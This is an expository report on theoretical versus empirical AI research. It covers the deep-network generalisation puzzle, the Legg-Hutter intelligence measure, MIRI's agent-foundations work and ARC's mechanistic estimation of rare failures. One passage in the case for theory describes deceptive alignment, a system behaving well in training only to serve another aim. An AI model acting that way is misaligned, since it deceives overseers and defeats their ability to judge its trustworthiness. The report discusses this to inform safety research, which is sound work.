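# Theoretical and empirical research in understanding intelligence and AI systems

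## What counts as theory and as experiment in AI research

Research on artificial intelligence is mainly theoretical or empirical. Theoretical work uses definitions, arguments, mathematical models or proofs, while empirical work builds, trains, tests and measures systems. Researchers disagree about which teaches more about intelligence and AI systems. The field's engineering is far ahead of its explanations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues for theory but concedes that engineers still train neural networks by methods found largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice.

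In this debate, capability means what an AI system can do, regardless of what people use it for, and alignment means making the system pursue what its developers or users intend. A system can be very capable but poorly aligned, and a single piece of research can be relevant to both capability and alignment.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes it through layers of multiplication and addition with a simple nonlinear step after each, and produces an output, such as a score for each of ten possible labels. Deep learning means training networks with many such layers.

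The parameters start out random. Training then repeats one small step. The computer runs some examples through the network and calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly (the gradient), and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

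Here $\theta$ is the whole list of parameters, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. This procedure is gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent when each step uses only a small random batch of examples. The learning rate, the batch size, and the width and depth of the network are hyperparameters, which people choose before training.

Simon and colleagues point out that a researcher can record every weight, gradient and loss value during this process. The process is still hard to understand because of how many parts it has and how they interact.

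### Four kinds of work

"Theory" and "experiment" are too broad for what follows, so this report distinguishes four kinds of work. Some researchers prove theorems about idealised systems. Others do conceptual work, clarifying questions and concepts without proofs or data. Others build mathematical models and check their numerical predictions against measurements, which is partly theoretical and partly empirical. Others run experiments on trained systems. A single paper often combines several of these, and all four can address the same question, such as why a network that can memorise random labels still performs well on new data.

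According to Simon and colleagues, the earliest theorists of machine learning asked what simple models could represent at all. Once learning came to look like a statistical problem, they asked when a model trained on a limited sample will generalise, that is, do well on examples it has not seen. In classical learning theory, the answer is a theorem relating two kinds of error. A model's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) set out the central result in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Given enough data, the two errors will probably be close for every model in a class at once, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the class has finite capacity. Capacity is roughly how flexibly the class can fit any sample, and a smaller capacity gives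 a stronger guarantee.

For a neural network, the hypothesis class is the set of functions it can compute with different weights, and the capacity of this class grows with the number of weights. Deep networks often have far more weights than training examples. According to classical intuition, they should fit the noise in their training data and fail on new data.

### The random-label experiment

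Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this worry in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained several networks on CIFAR10, a standard collection with 50,000 training images in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. Then they replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again, without retuning the hyperparameters. This removed any relationship between image and label that the networks could learn.

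| Network | Parameters | Random labels fitted in training | Accuracy on new images after random labels | Accuracy on new images after true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

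The Inception network memorised all 50,000 random labels but did no better than chance on new images, because the labels had no relation to the images. With true labels, it also fitted all the training data, and it classified 85.75% of new images correctly. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, with more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and error on new images rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. So the networks learned the remaining signal while memorising the rest.

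The trouble for classical theory is easiest to see with Rademacher complexity, one of its measures of capacity. For a class $H$ of models that answer $+1$ or $-1$, and training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

$$\text{the average, over random } s, \text{ of } \; \max_{h \in H} \; \frac{s_1 h(x_1) + s_2 h(x_2) + \dots + s_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

where each $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by the toss of a coin. In words: how well can the best model in the class match random labels? That is very nearly what the experiment measured, and the answer was "almost perfectly". The complexity is then close to its maximum of 1, and a bound built on it promises nothing.

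The same training procedure, with the same settings, also reached the memorising solutions, so the classical account cannot be defended by saying that training only ever reaches a small, simple subset of what the network can represent. Theorists had also used uniform stability, a property of the training algorithm, instead of capacity, but it does not depend on the labels and so cannot distinguish the two runs. Appealing to regularisers, which are techniques meant to stop a network fitting noise, does not work either. Two examples are training on randomly cropped copies of the images (a form of data augmentation) and penalising large weights (weight decay). Switching both on raised Inception's accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, which is a useful gain, but the network had already learned without them.

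Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that the classical theorems still hold and that deep networks fail to meet their conditions. The puzzle was also not entirely new. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces it to work by Bartlett in 1996 and Neyshabur and colleagues in 2014, credits the random-label experiment with sharpening it, and states that no satisfactory explanation had yet appeared. The experiment showed that a standard explanation did not apply, but it did not provide a new one.

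### The same question in proofs, concepts and models

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can represent any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ numbers each. Their training set had 50,000 cropped CIFAR10 images of 2,352 numbers each, so about 102,000 weights would be enough in principle, and Inception had about sixteen times that many. The proof establishes that memorising is possible but doesn't explain why it does so little harm.

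*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes a deliberately simple learner. Each input has an informative part and a string of irrelevant bits. If the learner has seen an input before, it repeats the stored label, even if that label is noisy. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote among training examples with the same informative part. The learner memorises all its training data, but with enough irrelevant bits, a new input almost never matches an old one, so the learner almost never reproduces the stored noise.

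Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, proved something similar for a method that people do use. Linear regression predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of the inputs. With more weights than examples, many settings fit noisy data exactly, and the standard choice is the one with the smallest norm (the shortest vector of weights). Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the noise then adds to the prediction error an amount proportional to

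$$\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $k$ counts the directions in which the data vary strongly, and $R$ is the effective number of faint directions left over. Take 1,000 examples, ten strong directions and 100,000 equally faint ones. Each term is 0.01. The noise has gone into the weights, but it is spread so thinly over unimportant directions that it barely affects predictions. With only 1,000 faint directions the second term would be 1, and the overfitting would hurt. (A separate condition keeps the true signal from distortion.)

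That result is still about regression. A proof from October 2026 gets closer to deep networks by leaving out the training algorithm. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) consider a learner that picks a network at random from all the weight settings that fit the data. If a small network, $w$ units wide and $d$ layers deep, would explain the data, then a random fitting network of width $W$ and depth $D$ has an error rate of at most about $wdWD/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is because a small good network has an enormous number of near-equivalents among the settings of the large one, and with enough data these outnumber the settings that fit the training examples but fail elsewhere. If so, gradient descent may not need to be especially good at finding good solutions. But running this learner is infeasible, so the theorem is not about the networks people train.

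Proofs like these apply only where their assumptions hold, and the assumptions here are restrictive. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that whether memorised noise does harm can depend on whether the data follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all the work on harmless memorisation in neural networks needs data with many more dimensions than there are examples. CIFAR10 has 2,352 dimensions and 50,000 examples, so most of those proofs don't cover the experiment that made the question famous. The effect itself also has limits. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, the losses on training data and new data cannot both be small in most practical settings.

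Conceptual work is needed to clarify what "simple" means. A popular explanation holds that, among all the networks that fit the data, training tends to select the simplest, and that simple models generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation draws its support from a classical theorem about the simplicity of a class of models, and they know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of a single model. How simple a single model looks also depends on the language used to describe it. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ are simple to describe, with just one parameter, yet as a class they have infinite capacity. Calling a trained network simple therefore explains little until someone says in what sense it is simple and why that kind of simplicity should help it generalise.

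This argument needed no data or new mathematics, and it changes what would count as an answer. It also helps in interpreting the proof by Madhow and Wang, which appeared two months later. Their theorem connects randomly chosen networks that fit the data to good performance, but only if a small network can explain the data. That is the kind of assumption about the world that Sterkenburg and colleagues want justified, so the proof seems mostly to shift what needs explaining to that assumption.

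Mathematical models checked against measurement take yet another route. One of them replaces a network by its straight-line approximation around its starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta - \theta_0)$$

Training this linearised network on a squared-error loss amounts to a form of regression with an exact solution. Given the structure of the data, mathematicians can calculate the network's expected error on new examples, and Simon and colleagues show that these calculations agree with experiment. The model also reproduces double descent, in which error on new data falls as networks grow, rises as they become just large enough to fit all the training data, and then falls again.

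Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, argues that an idea is worth keeping if it predicts an observable effect in modern models, and uses linearisation as an example. If linearisation captures something real, an ordinary network should behave like its linearised version early in training, more closely the wider it is, and then diverge as its internal representations change. Lee and colleagues ran that comparison on image networks in 2019 and saw the early agreement. The later divergence matters as much, because linearised networks do not learn new internal features and so often make learning appear to need more data than it does.

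### Explaining, predicting and controlling

People in this debate use "understanding" in at least three senses: explaining why something happens, predicting what will happen, and controlling it. A result can provide one without the others.

Deep learning researchers can usually control how a network behaves without being able to explain it. Gal (2015), in *The Science of Deep Learning*, compared this to making fire by rubbing sticks together, where one can find better sticks by trial and error and never learn why fire is hot. For example, data augmentation raised Inception's accuracy on ImageNet from 59.80% to 72.95% with no other regulariser on, but networks also generalise without it, so it can't be the basic reason they generalise.

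Scaling laws are measured relationships between a model's loss and its size, data and computation. They predict the loss without explaining it, and Simon and colleagues say the reason the laws take the form they do is still unknown.

A theory can correctly explain which solution a training method selects without predicting how well that solution performs. Zhang and colleagues showed that gradient descent in linear models selects the solution with the smallest norm. They then tested whether a smaller norm meant better performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A preprocessing step raised the norm from about 220 to 390, yet the error on new digits fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

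Some research combines these senses. Gal explained dropout, a regulariser that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, in terms of Bayesian probability. The explanation implied that the output of a certain procedure should track the model's uncertainty. Experiments tested that, and the same theory suggested new network designs. Gal thought machine learning was unusually well suited to such work because one person can go from hypothesis to experiment in a day. A more recent example is a rule, derived from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks, for adjusting hyperparameters as a network grows. It lets engineers tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one, though Simon and colleagues admit that the theory doesn't fully explain how well the rule works at the widths people use.

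### The dispute

Researchers disagree about whether theory or experiment should lead in the study of intelligence and AI systems, and so about what to work on next. Some put theory first because they think experiments teach little until researchers have the right concepts and mathematics. For them, an early task is deconfusion, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's word for turning a vague question into one that people can work on. Others think researchers learn most by building, training and measuring real systems, and that theory developed without this work is likely to describe something other than those systems. A third group thinks deep learning can have a mathematical science much like physics, provided that theorists start from what they can measure in training and make predictions that experiments could prove wrong.

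## The case for theory first

Most people who would put theory first are thinking of AI systems far more capable than today's. Engineers usually learn from failures, such as a bridge collapse, by finding the cause and correcting it in the next design. That works when people can see the failure and recover from it. A very capable system with the wrong goal might cause irreversible harm, possibly without warning. In what researchers call deceptive alignment, a system behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other aim. Developers can learn very little from watching such a system behave well, because a trustworthy system would behave the same way.

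Developers need to know what a system will do in situations nobody has tested, but experiments cover only the tested ones. To apply experimental results to untested situations, developers need a reason to believe that those situations resemble the tested ones, and that reason has to come from understanding how the system works. Advocates of theory first argue that experiments can't supply this understanding until the concepts are clear. For example, a researcher who wants to measure whether a network is "optimising for" some goal must first decide what would count as doing so.

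The first step depends on how much people can learn from the failures of weaker systems, which is disputed. The second is hard to deny, though a partial understanding may be enough. The final step matters most here because only it implies that theory has to come before experiment, not just alongside it. It is also the easiest to doubt, because scientists have often arrived at clear concepts by experimenting with muddled ones.

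### Deconfusion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, built its research around that final step. In 2018 Nate Soares, writing for MIRI, described deconfusion as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. When he was ten, it puzzled him that 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and he wondered what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he could think about infinity clearly, though he was no better a mathematician than they were, because later mathematicians had worked out coherent concepts that he only had to learn.

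Soares thought some of this had already happened with AI risk. In 1998, people said that "we could just unplug it", or that a machine clever enough to kill everyone would also be clever enough to see that it shouldn't. Twenty years later, a fourteen-year-old could skip those conversations by reading a book.

Soares thought other ideas were still confused, including "optimisation" and "aiming". For example, a program that plays Go intuitively poses no danger of taking over the world, however much computing power it has, because it reasons about a board and not about the world. Perhaps a dangerous system has to contain a small model of the whole of reality. But then a hunter-gatherer's beliefs about a forest full of spirits must count as such a model, while a chessboard must not. Soares couldn't explain why one would count and the other wouldn't, and he took this as a sign that nobody had yet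 stated the alignment problem properly.

MIRI wanted answers to such questions so that future developers would have a clear view of the problem, though it didn't expect the answers to show engineers how to build a safe system. It compared the situation to trying to land on the Moon before anyone had Newtonian mechanics or calculus.

Soares also appealed to the history of science, but his example supports his case less than he suggests. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic effects and recorded them in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell read the notes and reduced them to a few equations, which other people could learn and build on. This shows the value of formal concepts, but Faraday's experiments came first, and it's hard to see how Maxwell could have found the equations without them.

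It is also hard to know whether one has become less confused. Soares admitted that the evidence for MIRI's progress was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. By then MIRI had also begun building software to test its intuitions, though it kept the details private. So even the people most committed to theory were not proposing to do without experiments.

### A formula for intelligence

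Intelligence itself is a good test of what formal work can do for a vague idea. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions from experts and condensed them: intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote this as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent, $\pi$, can be any rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, $\mu$, is a rule that uses the same history to return an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. The agent then sees the coins and gets a dollar if it was right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased,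 an intelligent agent eventually detects the bias and changes its guess.

$V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment over the whole future. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, so that the sum is finite and they don't have to choose a discount rate for future rewards. $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance.

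$K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity.

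Suppose, with invented numbers, that two simple games take 10 bits each to describe and chess takes 1,000. A chess computer that earns the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere scores $2^{-1000}$, which is almost zero. A crude learner that gets half the reward in each of the simple games scores $2 \times 0.5 \times 2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess at world-champion level, below a program that just keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation.

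The weighting is a numerical version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. On an intelligence test, the right continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the four numbers, but its next value is 58. Under Legg and Hutter's weighting, an agent that assumes the simpler pattern does better on average.

Writing down the formula clears up several confusions. Intelligence no longer has to resemble human intelligence. An environment's complexity is different from its difficulty, since a very complex environment might give the full reward whatever the agent does. And because the goal enters through the reward, a high score doesn't show whether the goal is good. Someone who argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see what is right must therefore mean something else by "intelligent" or supply a further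 argument. The formula settles this only by definition, but it does show where that further argument is needed.

The definition also sets an upper limit on intelligence, which is the score of AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter had described earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, weights each by $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Mathematicians have proved that its performance approaches the best possible in any environment where a general agent could achieve this.

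Nobody can build it, though, or calculate anyone's score, because no program can calculate $K$ in general. Legg and Hutter accepted this, but argued that a definition is different from a test. They pointed out that mathematicians define randomness in a way that nobody can fully check, then check for as many regularities as they can. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and acknowledged that building one was not straightforward.

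Other difficulties are about the definition itself. Changing the reference computer changes the weights, which can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents but admitted they had no elegant solution. They also couldn't say how well a human would score, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might do better, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weighting.

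The problem that mattered most to MIRI is that the agent is outside its world. The formula treats the agent and environment as separate systems that exchange symbols. The environment can't damage the agent or alter its program, the agent can't tamper with the machinery that issues its reward, and thinking takes no time. AIXI considers every computable world, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of those worlds contains it. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it acts on and is much smaller than that world.

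### Agents inside their world

MIRI calls this problem embedded agency. It is part of agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents and their beliefs, goals and decisions. MIRI published its first agenda on agent foundations in 2014. As Soares described it, an embedded agent is smaller than its environment and has no clean boundary with it. The agent has to reason about itself, and some of its parts may work against others.

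If two AIXI agents meet, each is part of the other's environment, but neither can represent the other, because AIXI considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will probably output, even when that program can consult the same oracle. A program could ask what it is about to do and then do the opposite, so they let the oracle answer at random in such cases to avoid contradiction. They proved that a consistent oracle of this kind exists mathematically, though no one could build it. Agents that use it can treat one another as ordinary parts of the world.

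Logical induction deals with reasoners that are smaller than the world they reason about, and in particular with their lack of time to think everything through. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who sees every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such a reasoner would assign a probability of either 0 or 1 to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7. A person who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly say one in ten, but the standard theory does not explain why that is sensible.

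In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI answered this with an imagined betting market. Traders buy and sell mathematical statements, each of which pays one dollar if it is true. A statement's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for it. Meanwhile, a slow, reliable process keeps proving theorems. The reasoner must set prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit the market. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.

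They proved that a computer program can meet this requirement, and that its prices then converge to consistent probabilities. If some quick procedure generates a series of true statements, the market comes to price them near one dollar as they appear, often long before anyone could prove them. If a series of digits has no pattern that an efficient trader could find, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches ten cents. The reasoner also comes to trust its own later beliefs, roughly as one would hope.

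This is a real advance on a question that had long been vague, and no experiment would have produced it. But it is far from practical, because the program is much too slow to run on anything interesting and most of the guarantees hold only in the limit. Soares claimed only that it gave a clue to why people say "probably" in mathematics, and that it might bear on how real AI systems reason.

### Estimating without sampling

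The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, works on a related problem much closer to present systems. A neural network's average behavior follows from its weights, just as a digit of π follows from the definition of π. Nobody can calculate that average exactly, so people run the network on a sample of inputs and average the results. ARC wants to estimate it from the weights instead.

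ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why this would help with safety. Suppose developers have a second program that flags catastrophic outputs. They could train a model to minimize the probability of a flag if they could measure that probability. But when a catastrophe happens on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly find none.

Knowing a model's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Suppose an output is catastrophic exactly when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and suppose we can tell from the weights that the three are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million samples in total, whereas finding all three together by random sampling takes about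 $10^{18}$.

A single unit is enough to show how an estimate can avoid samples altogether. The commonest unit in a neural network takes a number $z$ and returns $\max(0, z)$: it passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. Let $z$ follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unit's average output is

$$\int_0^\infty z \, \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \, e^{-z^2/2} \, dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$

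One line of calculus gives the answer to any number of decimal places, while sampling converges on it slowly. The output's standard deviation is about 0.584, so the average of 10,000 samples has a standard error of $0.584/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or about 0.006. Reducing the standard error to 0.0001 would take about 34 million samples.

In a network, each unit receives a weighted sum of the outputs from the layer before. A sum of many small contributions is usually close to a bell curve, so the same trick nearly works again. If the sum has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the unit's average output is

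$$m \, \Phi(m/s) + s \, \varphi(m/s)$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left. For $m = 0.5$ and $s = 1$ this gives 0.698. The procedure carries the means and spreads forward one layer at a time until it reaches the output, and never runs the network on an input.

Units in one layer share their inputs, so their outputs are correlated and the sums are not exactly bell curves. ARC therefore tracks quantities called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and correlations, and the higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more orders takes more computation but gives a better estimate if the network is wide enough.

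ARC's wider conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Roughly, for any kind of network there is an estimator that takes the weights and a short explanation of their structure, and does at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computation. The explanation may be as long as the network and as unreadable to people, because it is meant for an algorithm.

ARC's first attempt at stating this was flawed because the "explanation" could simply contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC now requires the estimator to answer a range of questions about the network, chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. This is deconfusion, and it is more persuasive than the historical examples because people can test the new statement.

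The estimator has to be "mechanistic", a term ARC explains by example but has not defined. Suppose a simple argument from the network's structure predicts an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs. A sampling method concludes that the average is 1. A mechanistic method changes its answer only for those hundred inputs, until somebody gives it a structural reason to change its answer for the rest. The point of this seemingly perverse rule is to avoid trusting a system because of how it behaved while people were watching.

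### What ARC has shown on networks

In 2025 ARC reported methods that compete with sampling on several random problems. One problem was to find the probability that a random direction lies on the right side of each of a set of randomly chosen planes. ARC also believed it had a method for networks with random weights.

The full result came in May 2026 in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studies plain layered networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) that still have their random starting weights. The estimator takes the weights of one particular network and estimates that network's average output over random inputs. Much of the mathematics of very wide networks instead averages over all the networks that could have been drawn.

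For a network of width $n$ and a typical error of $\varepsilon$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, so its advantage over sampling grows with the width. The proof holds for networks with a fixed number of layers and units that compute a polynomial, when the target error is fairly small ($\varepsilon^2$ no larger than about $1/n^2$).

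They then tested the method on ordinary $\max(0, z)$ units in networks 256 units wide, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true answer. With two hidden layers, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the methods began to do worse than sampling once they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. The methods also often do worse than sampling when compared by running time, because nobody has optimised the code for the hardware.

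The theory helped make the method work, rather than only justifying it afterward. In 2022, ARC introduced the basic idea of passing cumulants through a computation. The error analysis showed that two corrections were necessary, and predicted that without them the error would stop shrinking as networks got wider. Wu and colleagues confirmed this prediction by removing the corrections.

The results on rare events are the ones relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that each unit returned 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output a small probability. Using about as much compute as drawing 5,700 samples, their method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error under 30%. With the same compute, sampling would usually produce no such event, and its estimates are less accurate than guessing zero.

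All these results are for untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimator's explanation slightly at each training step, and ARC expects it to be much harder. Low-order cumulants carry most of the information in a random network, but training can make particular high-order ones important, and the estimator has to identify them. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent.

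Researchers cannot yet fully explain even some very small trained networks. The best-studied ones in ARC's *AlgZoo* read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest, a task any large language model can do easily. For the network that reads two numbers and has 10 parameters, ARC's researchers derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights, very close to the measured rate. They think they more or less understand the one with 32 parameters. The next one they worked on seriously reads ten numbers, has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. They identified what a handful of its sixteen internal units compute, and built a better network by hand, but could not turn this into a good estimate of the original's accuracy. ARC would regard matching random sampling on that network as a major research breakthrough.

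Michael Winer of ARC lists more gaps in a personal overview from 2026. ARC has spent very little time on real-world inputs, which don't follow a convenient bell curve, or on how to specify the good behaviour a system should be aligned to. It does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of its central problem, which is finding structure in trained weights and passing it to an estimator. Winer says continued failure on toy examples would be a huge red flag.

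Studying a finished network may also be hopeless in principle. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn anything from its code except what it does, and a network's weights might hide its structure in the same way. ARC therefore proposes to watch the whole of training and record structure as it forms. It hopes that finding the explanation would take about as much computation as training, which would roughly double the total computation.

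### Systems built without the theory

The obvious objection to putting theory first is that the most capable AI systems owe almost nothing to it. Engineers got remarkably far with large networks, a great deal of data and computation, and trial and error, without calculating Legg-Hutter scores or using logical inductors. Many people had thought that building general intelligence would require deep insight into what intelligence is, and that the same insight would show how to steer it. Perhaps alignment will also advance without that insight, through work on narrow questions about existing systems.

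This is right as a claim about capability, and MIRI had conceded it in advance. Soares wrote in 2018 that humanity probably did not need coherent concepts to reach general AI. Evolution had produced human intelligence without any theory of intelligence, and humans later invented birth control, which thwarts the reproduction that evolution had, in effect, selected them for. This was why Soares worried: people might build a powerful system by the same blind method and find that it pursued goals they had not intended. So the success of trial and error doesn't refute the argument for theory and, if anything, makes the first step more urgent.

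The theorems of agent foundations are about agents that nobody is building, and their connection to trained networks is still mostly a hope, which weakens the practical case for theory first. Time is also short, and theory is hard to speed up when each step depends on the one before it.

In its December 2020 strategy update, MIRI announced that the research directions it had begun in 2017, which involved building software, had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in them to make them the main effort. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In these updates MIRI did not withdraw the claim that safety needs clearer concepts, and the theorems on logical induction still hold. But MIRI had argued hardest for this approach, and its conclusion that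 the work probably couldn't be finished matters to anyone deciding what to work on.

Christiano disputes that the objection applies to ARC. When it came up again in 2026, he replied that many theorists had long expected large neural networks to scale to general intelligence. He himself had argued ten years earlier that this might happen without any new idea about how intelligence works, and that alignment research should focus on that possibility. ARC designs its methods for the networks that companies now train, and if the methods succeed, developers could apply them directly to language models. He describes the work as an ambitious bet on foundations, with a different balance of risk and reward from incremental research.

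That is a fair answer about ARC's aim, and the 2026 theorem now backs it with a result. It is still unclear whether the methods will work on those systems. ARC is publicly testing part of its approach through a contest with AIcrowd, which offers at least $100,000 for better estimates on random networks. The 432-parameter network would be a better test because it has been trained.

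## The case for experiment first

Researchers who put experiment first mostly accept that a very capable AI system would be dangerous to test, but they doubt anyone can work out how to make one safe without doing any experiments. Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher, made this case in 2022 against people who wanted to solve alignment in advance, mainly by argument. He thought they were very unlikely to succeed, because people reason badly when nothing corrects them and because few fields have advanced that way.

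### How arguments go astray

Part of the trouble is the number of possible arguments. A reasoner can make many valid moves at each step, but few of them lead anywhere useful. With 20 moves to choose from at each step, there are $20^{10}$ ten-step arguments, or about ten trillion. Checking the logic rules out the invalid ones but doesn't show which of the rest are worth following.

Millidge's example is evolution. Natural selection follows from a few facts: offspring resemble their parents, some individuals leave more offspring than others, and the difference depends partly on inherited traits. Animal breeders had known all this for thousands of years, but nobody put together the full theory until Darwin and Wallace in the nineteenth century. This is good evidence that unaided reasoning is weak. It is more awkward for the claim that fields mainly lack data, because the data were there and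 people lacked the idea. (Darwin and Wallace had both spent years collecting specimens abroad, though, which may be why the idea came to them.)

Errors also accumulate. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each of them 90% sure, and the conclusion needs all ten. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Now suppose the researcher tests each step and redoes any that fail. The test catches nine errors in ten and never rejects a correct step. A step that passes is then right with probability $0.9/(0.9 + 0.01)$, or about 0.989, and all ten are right about 90% of the time. The researcher is as likely as before to make a mistake on each attempt, but the tests catch most mistakes before anyone builds on them.

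The 35% is the chance that the argument works. Even if it fails, its conclusion might be true for some other reason. The calculation also matters little for mathematical proofs, where other people can check each step. If a proof has a hundred steps and each is 99.99% certain, the chance that all of them are right is still about 99%. So Millidge's argument barely applies to the theorem on logical induction or ARC's theorem on random networks. It does apply to the informal reasoning that connects such theorems to the AI systems people will build, and the case for putting theory first relies heavily on that reasoning.

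Millidge's other point is about what happens to a whole field. When there is little evidence, many theories fit it equally well, and researchers have no reason to move from one to another. Probability theory makes this precise. If $A$ and $B$ are rival theories and $D$ is the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence was under $A$ as under $B$. Suppose one school starts out thinking $A$ is nine times as likely as $B$, and another thinks the reverse. If both theories predict the evidence equally well, the last factor is 1 and the two schools stay as far apart as they were, however long they argue. If an experiment then gives a result that was a hundred times as likely under $A$ as under $B$, the first school's odds become 900 to 1 in favour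 of $A$, and the second school's become about 11 to 1, also in favour of $A$.

Millidge thinks that a field without such experiments divides into schools. In each, a charismatic founder supplies the main arguments and followers fill in details. Everyone is busy and excited, but decades later little has changed. He sees this pattern in chemistry before the seventeenth century, in most of medicine before the twentieth and in much of philosophy today. He tentatively adds high-energy physics, where new data are scarce, which would mean that this can happen even to very talented mathematicians.

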